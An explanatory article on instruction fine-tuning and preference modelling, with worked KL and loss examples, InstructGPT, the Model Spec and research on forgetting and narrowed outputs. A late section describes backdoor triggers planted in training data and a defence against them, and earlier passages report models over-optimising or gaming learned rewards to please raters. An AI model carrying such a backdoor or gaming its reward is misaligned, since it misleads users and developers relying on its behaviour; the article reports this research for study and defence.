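# Instruction fine-tuning and preference modelling: shaping what a language model does

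## What a pretrained model does and what the two methods change

Instruction fine-tuning and preference modelling are two ways of training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Instruction fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to produce similar ones. Preference modelling trains a second model to predict judgements about which answers are better than others, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores higher. These two steps together are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers generally use both methods, starting with fine-tuning, and the two account for much of the difference between a text predictor and an assistant.

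### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the model in the company OpenAI's first experiments with preferences over text, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

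p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web. This objective does not specifically train the model to answer questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by its answer, by another question, as in a list or an exam paper, or by nothing, as in a thread that nobody replied to. A good predictor gives some probability to each of these continuations.

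OpenAI's GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, often went wrong in this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a computer program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, although GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time. Larger and newer pretrained models still do this. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush and goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding.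 Tülu 3 405B, a model with the further training, produced two sentences about Bush and stopped.

The right name was in both outputs. Lambert thinks later training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, and cites OLMoE, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed almost entirely in their later training. Users can draw out some of these abilities without any training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, so that another answer becomes the most likely continuation (few-shot prompting). Requests without examples tend to do worse, and Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that this is because such requests look less like the text the model was pretrained on.

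### One request, three answers

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A pupil wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks an assistant for a sentence saying so. The model has already had its instruction fine-tuning. Real models can produce an enormous number of replies, but in this example there are only three.

| Answer | Content | Probability |
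|---|---|---|
| A | Corrects the mistake briefly | 0.5 |
| B | Agrees, and supplies the sentence | 0.3 |
| C | Corrects the mistake at length, under headings | 0.2 |

A *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The last column of the table is the policy for the pupil's request. A *demonstration* is a request paired with a good answer written by a person or another model, such as the pupil's request with answer A. Training on that pair makes A more probable, token by token. A *comparison* records which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged better, such as A over B. Nobody has to write a good answer to make a comparison, and unlike a demonstration, a comparison also shows that B is the sort of answer to avoid.

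A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to many comparisons so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Its probabilities for the three answers stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the policy changes.

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, weight it by the policy's probability, and add up:

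KL = Σ policy(y) × ln[ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

Suppose training moves the policy to 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. Then

KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.110 + 0 = 0.126 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An unchanged policy scores 0. A policy that always gives A scores ln(1/0.5), about 0.69 nats, and one that always gives C scores ln(1/0.2), about 1.61, because C was rarer to begin with. An answer that the reference model gives one time in a million would cost nearly 14.

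In preference training, developers usually subtract β times this quantity from the reward. A smaller β lets training move the policy further to raise the score. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the raters judged, where the reward model's scores are more reliable, and discourages it from collapsing onto one stock answer. If the penalty is too small, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

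In a slightly idealised account, a model that has not been fine-tuned would put much of the probability after the pupil's request on text that is not an answer, such as further homework questions. Instruction fine-tuning moves that probability onto answers, and preference training then shifts it among A, B and C.

### From games to text

Researchers developed reward learning from comparisons in games and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that a person can recognise when done well but may be unable to demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score clips from these choices, and the agent trained on the scores while contractors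 continued to compare new clips. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute scores because people found them easier to give in some settings and they were just as useful. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the backflip took about an hour of human time.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as the policy and the KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary language. When the task was to continue a passage in a given style, people preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the untuned one 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models were what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries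 to human-written ones, quite possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The models had learned to produce what raters rewarded, which was only partly what the researchers intended.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarising with larger models, closer supervision of the raters and 64,832 comparisons. They argued that imitation alone falls short because training a model to reproduce human summaries penalises an invented fact no more than a wrong synonym, and the model learns from poor examples as well as good ones. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations. Such gaps are partly due to length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries.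 At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the advantage over supervised training.

Instruction tuning developed separately. Wei and colleagues, at Google, took 62 large public datasets that already existed for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, and rephrased them as written instructions, with ten templates for each. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on these instructions and tested it on types of task kept out of training. Their model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. A model trained on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method to train an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unfamiliar datasets at about a sixteenth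 of the size.

In Google's experiments, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, whereas T0, with 11 billion, clearly improved. These results may not conflict, because the underlying models differ in design and pretraining.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined instruction fine-tuning and preference modelling, mostly using requests that customers had typed into the company's test page. They trained the models, which they called InstructGPT, in three stages.

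1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the contractors' preferences from these.
3. The fine-tuned model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. Reinforcement learning raised the reward model's score for those answers, less a KL penalty. The main version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, which recovered most of what the model would otherwise have lost on standard benchmarks.

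Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The 71% is probably the fairer figure, since GPT-3's output without examples is often not an attempt at the task. Both methods contributed. Fine-tuning on demonstrations beat careful prompting, and preference training beat fine-tuning. At full size, the two training runs took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

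The people judging the models had also supplied training data, so the researchers hired a separate group who had supplied none. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. However, these judgements reflect the preferences of a small, mostly English-speaking workforce following OpenAI's instructions, whose members agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this explicitly and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

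OpenAI also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using roughly a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Public datasets consist largely of classification and question answering because these tasks are easy to mark, but they made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the kinds of request customers made, plus comparisons, produced a model that raters preferred to those trained on the much larger public datasets.

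InstructGPT could accept a false premise, a fault that bears directly on the pupil's request. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

### The order of work in 2026

Developers still use the three stages, but they have added another kind of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a number matches the known solution or code passes its tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete example from Amazon, which starts from a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters. Amazon first fine-tunes the model on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of which contain answers that other models wrote. It then applies reinforcement learning in seven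 stages: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF.

Chang and colleagues put the preference reward last because it is the easiest to game, and this keeps the model's exposure to it short. During that stage, the model's win rate against an early GPT-4, as judged by another language model, rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard general prompts. An openly available reward model did all the scoring, so the human feedback was indirect. Chang and colleagues also describe fine-tuning as the stage that builds most of the broad capability, rather than a warm-up. Their difference from Lambert is partly one of emphasis, though with 9 million examples fine-tuning is clearly doing more than teaching a format.

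Other teams order the stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, places preference tuning between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, has RLHF as a separate stage after the automatic checks. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running the two together and sending each answer to the checking program or reward model that suits its task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model. Every prompt had an answer that a program could mark, and the team did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the training signal. That option is not available in the pupil example, because no simple program can decide whether the short correction serves a child better than the long one.

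## Instruction fine-tuning: building the examples and training on them

### Deciding what a good answer is

Someone has to decide how the model should behave before anyone can write a demonstration. The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations followed instructions from OpenAI, which now publishes a much longer statement of the behaviour it wants, the Model Spec. OpenAI last revised it on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI now groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

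These values can conflict, and so can instructions from different people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the revision, describes OpenAI's chain of command, which gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. A few hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply to users and developers alike. Most other policies are defaults. The model can infer from context what tone a user wants, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when someone explicitly asks it to. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

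The Spec also contains short sample answers to difficult requests, usually a good one beside a bad one. For a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer is a plan, and the bad one begins with the ethics of the venture. In a new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the views of supporters and critics, while the bad one slants the news to suit the user. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the new examples are too easy, with several reasons supporting the same answer, and so offer little help in hard cases. That would be a weakness in a guide for people writing demonstrations, who need guidance mainly when the right answer is unclear.

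The pupil wants a sentence saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Under the revised Spec, a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want to hear it. The pupil is mistaken and has not asked for fiction, so answer B, which supplies the sentence, looks wrong. Choosing between the short correction, A, and the long one, C, is harder. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has retired most of its detailed style guidance and that style should now adapt to what people prefer, which someone still has to find out.

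OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully behave as the Spec describes. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no set of examples covers every situation users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Where the answers come from

Human writers can supply answers that no existing model gives reliably. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the book, Lambert considers human data still necessary for unfamiliar kinds of task, which currently include professional work in healthcare and law. Such data is slow and expensive to collect, and writers differ in skill and care. They may also have little say over the values they put into the model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues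 (2026) point out that project managers and clients often decide which values take priority.

Most demonstrations now come from other models. In the procedure Lambert describes, developers start with good prompts, often written by people, and ask a strong model to write variations on them. The same model or another one then answers them all. This easily produces ten times as much data as the developers started with, and strong models answer most instructions well. But a smaller model trained on these answers has to imitate text quite unlike its own, including facts it does not know, and both problems matter later in training.

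Developers can also sample several answers from the model they are training, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. These answers are close to what the model already writes. However, developers need a way to recognise good answers, and they cannot collect answers that the model never gives. This method would work for the pupil's request, because the model in the example already gives answer A half the time and a developer could discard every B. It would work much less well on a pretrained model that usually responds with more homework questions.

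Fine-tuning datasets have grown much larger since ChatGPT's release. Lambert recalls that, just after the release, around 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a state-of-the-art model. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, in 2024, came to about 300 million tokens across roughly a million prompts, or about 300 tokens per prompt. At that length, 10,000 examples would total 3 million tokens. The reasoning data for Olmo 3, about a year later, came to about 20 billion tokens, and other teams have since used more than ten times that amount. Much of the growth from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 came from longer answers, because a model that reasons before answering needs demonstrations with the reasoning written out.

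Lambert nevertheless puts quality ahead of quantity. He thinks about a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point for preference training, and that further examples help less and less. Teams usually begin by mixing existing datasets, then remove as much data as they can without lowering performance. Meanwhile, they find the tests on which the model is behind and create examples for those skills.

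### Turning conversations into training sequences

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a program must convert each conversation into one. The *chat template* sets the format by putting special marker tokens around each message to show where it begins and ends, and whether it is a system message with background instructions, a user's message or the assistant's answer. In a longer conversation, all the earlier messages precede the new answer in the same sequence. When someone uses the trained model, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the marker that closes it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce this closing marker, which is partly why an assistant stops after answering while a pretrained model keeps writing.

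Model families use different markers. Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can break training. Templates have also become more complicated as models have learned to reason at length and use software tools. OpenAI's Harmony format, released with its gpt-oss models, divides the assistant's output into channels for private reasoning, tool calls and the answer the user sees.

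The training program then usually *masks* the system and user messages. The model still reads them as context, but they do not count towards the loss, which is the number that training reduces. Without masking, the model would also learn to write questions in the style of its users. In a conversation with several answers, developers can include all the assistant's messages in the loss or only the last one.

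With the prompt masked, the quality of the answers should matter more than the wording of the requests. To test how much the wording matters, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, garbled the instructions in a collection of 122,806 examples by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, and left the answers intact. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 65.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, after training on clean instructions and 66.0% when every instruction was garbled. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the garbled version scored 66.2% and the clean version 63.0%, but the scores rose and fell irregularly with the amount of garbling, so this gain may well be noise. These benchmarks are also a weak test of whether wording matters. The Llama model scored 65.8% on MMLU before any instruction tuning, so the result mainly shows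 that training on garbled requests does not damage what the model already knew.

### The loss, worked through

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, cross-entropy, but only on the answer's tokens. For a request x and an answer of T tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the request and on the correct tokens before it, whatever the model itself would have written there. Suppose that answer A to the pupil is just four tokens long, including the closing marker, and that the model has not yet had its instruction fine-tuning. It gives the four tokens these probabilities:

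| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Mean | | 1.151 |

The mean loss is 1.15. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the four token probabilities, 0.01. In the example, A has a probability of 0.5 after fine-tuning, which requires the mean loss to fall to −ln(0.5)/4, about 0.17.

Most of the loss comes from the improbable tokens. Raising the last token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would reduce the mean loss to 0.80, while raising the third's from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce it only to 1.12. Training pushes up each correct token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the last token gets a push of 0.9 and the third a push of 0.2. The push doesn't depend on the word's importance, so the last token gets the same push whether it corrects the pupil's mistake or is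 one of several equally good ways to end the sentence.

After each batch of examples, the program changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Lambert gives 256 sequences as a typical batch, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 in pretraining. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, might be 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining. The smaller changes are meant to prevent overfitting, since fine-tuning data is much narrower than pretraining text. If the program averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, as many do, an answer of 1,000 tokens counts 100 times as much as an answer of 10.

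Developers can also use the loss to choose examples. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, computed the loss on each example twice, once with the most similar other example in the prompt and once without it. If the similar example did not lower the loss, they took this as a sign that the model was weak at that kind of request and could learn from being trained on the example. They applied the method to Alpaca, a public set of 52,002 examples with answers by an older OpenAI model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the 520 highest-ranked examples scored 39.50 on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, compared with 27.75 for the same model trained on the full set.

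Some of that gain probably reflects problems with Alpaca. On another dataset, WizardLM, training on the best 1% of examples raised the same score only from 59.25 to 60.12. On both datasets, the models did better still in pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4 when Jiang and colleagues kept 15% of the data. Selection clearly helps when much of a dataset is poor, but 520 examples are not always enough.

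### The dispute over format

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches them which format to use with people. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

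Lin and colleagues, cited by Alajrami and colleagues, compared models' token probabilities before and after instruction tuning and found that most of the changes affected stylistic words, such as connectives. Lin's team also got a pretrained model to follow instructions using only a carefully designed prompt, so the model already had the ability before tuning.

Reasoning is harder to fit into this account. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that style and formatting stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the superficial part directly. The researchers defined it as whatever a pretrained model gains when they adapt only its last layer, which converts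 the model's internal state into scores for tokens. These gains accounted for much of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but they were not enough for good performance on mathematical reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the two sides have been using different meanings of "knowledge" and "capabilities". To avoid both words, they propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or small changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so their figures are upper limits.

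Some of the programs are short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, but the team could not improve substantially on that even with much longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also criticise the last-layer test, because training only that layer produced programs that were neither accurate nor short. They see no reason why superficial knowledge should be accessible only through a simple change to the output.

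These results show that a small amount of information can bring out a large part of a model's ability, but not that training adds only format. The same team's best mathematics score with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4% when they started from the pretrained version and 82.8% when they started from the version that had been through its developers' full later training. In instruction following, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The later training included data for both tasks, which may explain part of the rise, and it involved more than imitation. Even so, a gain of 24 points in mathematics is hard to describe as a change of format.

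How much fine-tuning has to teach probably depends on what follows it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports that, for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, examples that taught only the form of an answer were enough because reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The experiments covered only this small model and problems with checkable answers. Amazon used millions of demonstrations for Rufus-Air even though reinforcement learning followed. A team that stops after fine-tuning has more reason to include the reasoning in its demonstrations.

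### New facts and hallucination

If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge, demonstrations that contain new facts could train the model to make specific claims that its pretraining doesn't support, and it may learn to do the same on other subjects. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on factual questions and answers, keeping the dataset size fixed and varying the share of facts that the model didn't already know.

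The model learned the unfamiliar facts considerably more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had previously known, and these mistakes rose roughly linearly with the number of unfamiliar examples learned. Most of the harm therefore came late in training, and either stopping early or removing the unfamiliar examples reduced it. The experiment used short factual answers outside of conversation, so its figures may not apply to ordinary assistant data, where a single answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts.

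Ren and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by changing the knowledge in the training data. They describe instruction tuning as matching instructions to knowledge the model already has, while adding little new knowledge. Both findings are reasons not to train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers indiscriminately, because those answers are likely to contain more facts that the smaller model lacks than its own filtered answers do. Fine-tuning can still be useful for adding knowledge, but the findings suggest checking what the model knows before training it to sound informed.

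### Forgetting

Training on one task can also damage abilities that the data does not cover, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two teams compared how much forgetting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause in 2025. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, harder mathematics and safety. They fine-tuned on correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama or the model itself, sampled before training began.

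Both kinds of fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. On instruction following, fine-tuning on the larger model's answers could produce a bigger gain than reinforcement learning did, but it also caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on the model's own answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same performance on its new task, even after more passes through the data.

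Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same difference when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so the result does not depend on one badly chosen run. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas training on demonstrations can move the model towards a distant one.

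In the pupil example, suppose that a developer wants to eliminate answer B and does not mind which correction the model gives. The closest policy that does this divides B's probability between A and C in proportion to their original probabilities, giving A 0.71 and C 0.29. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. Reinforcement learning that rewards both corrections equally tends towards this policy, because it works with answers that the model already gives. If the developer instead fine-tunes on demonstrations that all look like C, the model moves towards always giving C. That policy also corrects the pupil every time, but its KL divergence from the original model is 1.61 nats.

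Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task, weighted by the original model's probabilities rather than the new policy's, predicted the amount of forgetting on old tasks. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they could work out which set of correct labels lay closest to the original model, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

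Chen and colleagues found that answers sampled once from the original model were not enough to prevent forgetting, but that sampling new ones at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This is practical for developers because it takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step. They also found that the KL penalty usually did not explain reinforcement learning's advantage, since removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

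Neither comparison settles what happens in a complete training process, because both started with models that were already instruction-tuned and rewarded answers only for correctness. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward can also cause forgetting, as it did in InstructGPT. Later fine-tuning can remove refusals and other behaviour that developers trained deliberately, so they have to consider this risk before releasing a model.

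### Losing the spread of answers

A subtler loss affects requests with no single right answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number between 1 and 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time. But it correctly gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply.

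Changing the sampling settings could not fix this. The *temperature* setting divides the differences between tokens' raw scores, so a higher temperature makes sampling more random. On some targets the favoured answer led the next by 14 nats. Reducing that gap to the one in a 70/30 split, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85, would require a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Warning the model about its bias or asking it to reason step by step did not help either.

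To find out whether tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual frequencies, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The pretrained models were not good at matching the targets either, and on one target the tuned Llama did better than its pretrained version.

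The developers of OLMo 2 released a copy of the model after each stage of its training, which allows a more precise comparison:

| OLMo 2 after | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| Training on preference pairs | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 0.442 |

Instruction fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the total increase. Preference training cannot be the only cause, because Mistral also shows the effect and its developers say it was fine-tuned without RLHF. Raters' preference for familiar answers can still narrow the output further. Additional training alone does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mainly code, without instruction tuning had an error of 0.168, slightly below the original's 0.203.

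Cross-entropy does not require this narrowing. If 70% of the demonstrations for a request gave answer A and 30% gave B, the loss would be lowest when the model assigned them probabilities of 70% and 30%. But most datasets have one answer per request, which may teach the model that each request has only one answer. Jang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The problem matters to researchers who use models in place of people in surveys. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 imaginary respondents and asked it 100 questions from American opinion polls. They ran some of the respondent-question pairs 50 times each, and 57% of those pairs produced the same answer every time. Adding up the imaginary respondents' answers gave an average error of 0.46 against the real polls, while asking the model directly to estimate the distribution of opinion gave 0.22. GPT-4o is an old model,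 and the open models in the comparison are small, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

### Poisoned examples

Datasets from public or unknown sources may also contain examples planted to make the model misbehave only when a particular phrase or style, called a trigger, appears in the request. The model's ordinary answers are largely unaffected. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, found that such hidden behaviour often survived further training on 128 clean examples. Their defence adds further, harmless triggers to the data so that the model learns to treat all the triggers alike, then trains it to ignore them. In tests where the hidden behaviour was rudeness, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, though the quality of ordinary answers fell somewhat in one of the two models. The attackers in these experiments had altered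 20% of the training data, far more than a real attacker could easily manage in a large collection.

### What imitation leaves out

Even clean, well-chosen demonstrations contain no information about how good or bad the model's other answers are. Suppose that fine-tuning on answer A has raised its probability to 0.7. If each answer is treated as a single unit, the loss is −ln(0.7), about 0.36, however the remaining 0.3 is divided. The loss is therefore the same whether the model spends the other 30% of the time giving C, the needlessly long correction, or B, which confirms the pupil's mistake.

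Raising A's probability reduces the total left for B and C, so demonstrations have some indirect effect on bad answers. But the developer cannot use A alone to teach the model that B is a more serious fault than C. Shenfeld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of the model's own poor answers by giving them a negative weight, and that fine-tuning has no such mechanism. The Model Spec's sample answers illustrate the same limit, since a developer can use the bad answer in each pair only as half of a comparison, not as a demonstration.

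## Collecting comparisons between answers

### Comparing instead of grading

Most developers ask people to compare answers rather than grade each one on a scale, such as 1 to 7. Neither method requires anyone to write a good answer, but comparisons are more consistent, because two raters can agree that answer A is better than answer B even if one gives A a 5 and the other gives it a 7.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), AI judges were more reliable when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. Two models judged six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. When they scored each piece separately, they agreed about which of two was better 75% of the time. When they compared each piece with a human reference answer, they agreed 88% of the time. Reaching a given level of reliability took about seven separate scores per piece, but fewer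 than two comparisons. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankers more often (73% of the time, against 63% to 69% for separate scores).

People can give different results when they grade answers than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both grades and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers, and the two disagreed for 58% of the pairs. That figure includes pairs that tied under one method but not the other, and the disagreements were mostly about answers of similar quality. Raters tended to give higher grades to denser answers, but to choose the more accurate one when they saw both. When people compared answers in the final test, a reward model trained on comparisons improved the original model's win rate by 11.2 points, and one trained on grades improved it by 5.3. When people graded the answers instead, the gains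 were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Comparisons also don't record how much a person cares about each kind of prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof that this is a problem. Suppose one policy is better at poems and another at medical questions. Two people agree about which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about poems and the other about medicine. Their comparisons are identical even though they want different policies, so no method that uses only the comparisons can choose the right policy for both.

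### Choosing the prompts

A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of requests that its training data covers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from each customer and removed near-duplicates and personal details. Contractors wrote the first prompts because few customers gave instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

Ouyang and colleagues note that a rater judging answers to customers' prompts has to guess what a stranger wanted. Raters who write their own prompts avoid this problem, but they may favour answers that agree with them. The pupil who asked about the Great Wall, for example, knows exactly what the request meant, but would quite possibly choose B. Lambert lists this possible bias as an open question in *Preference Data*, a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

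### Choosing the answers

The reward model will later score the policy's own answers, so developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current policy or a similar model. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons during training also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Meta gathered the comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. OpenAI did less of this for InstructGPT, where most comparisons used answers from models that had received only instruction fine-tuning.

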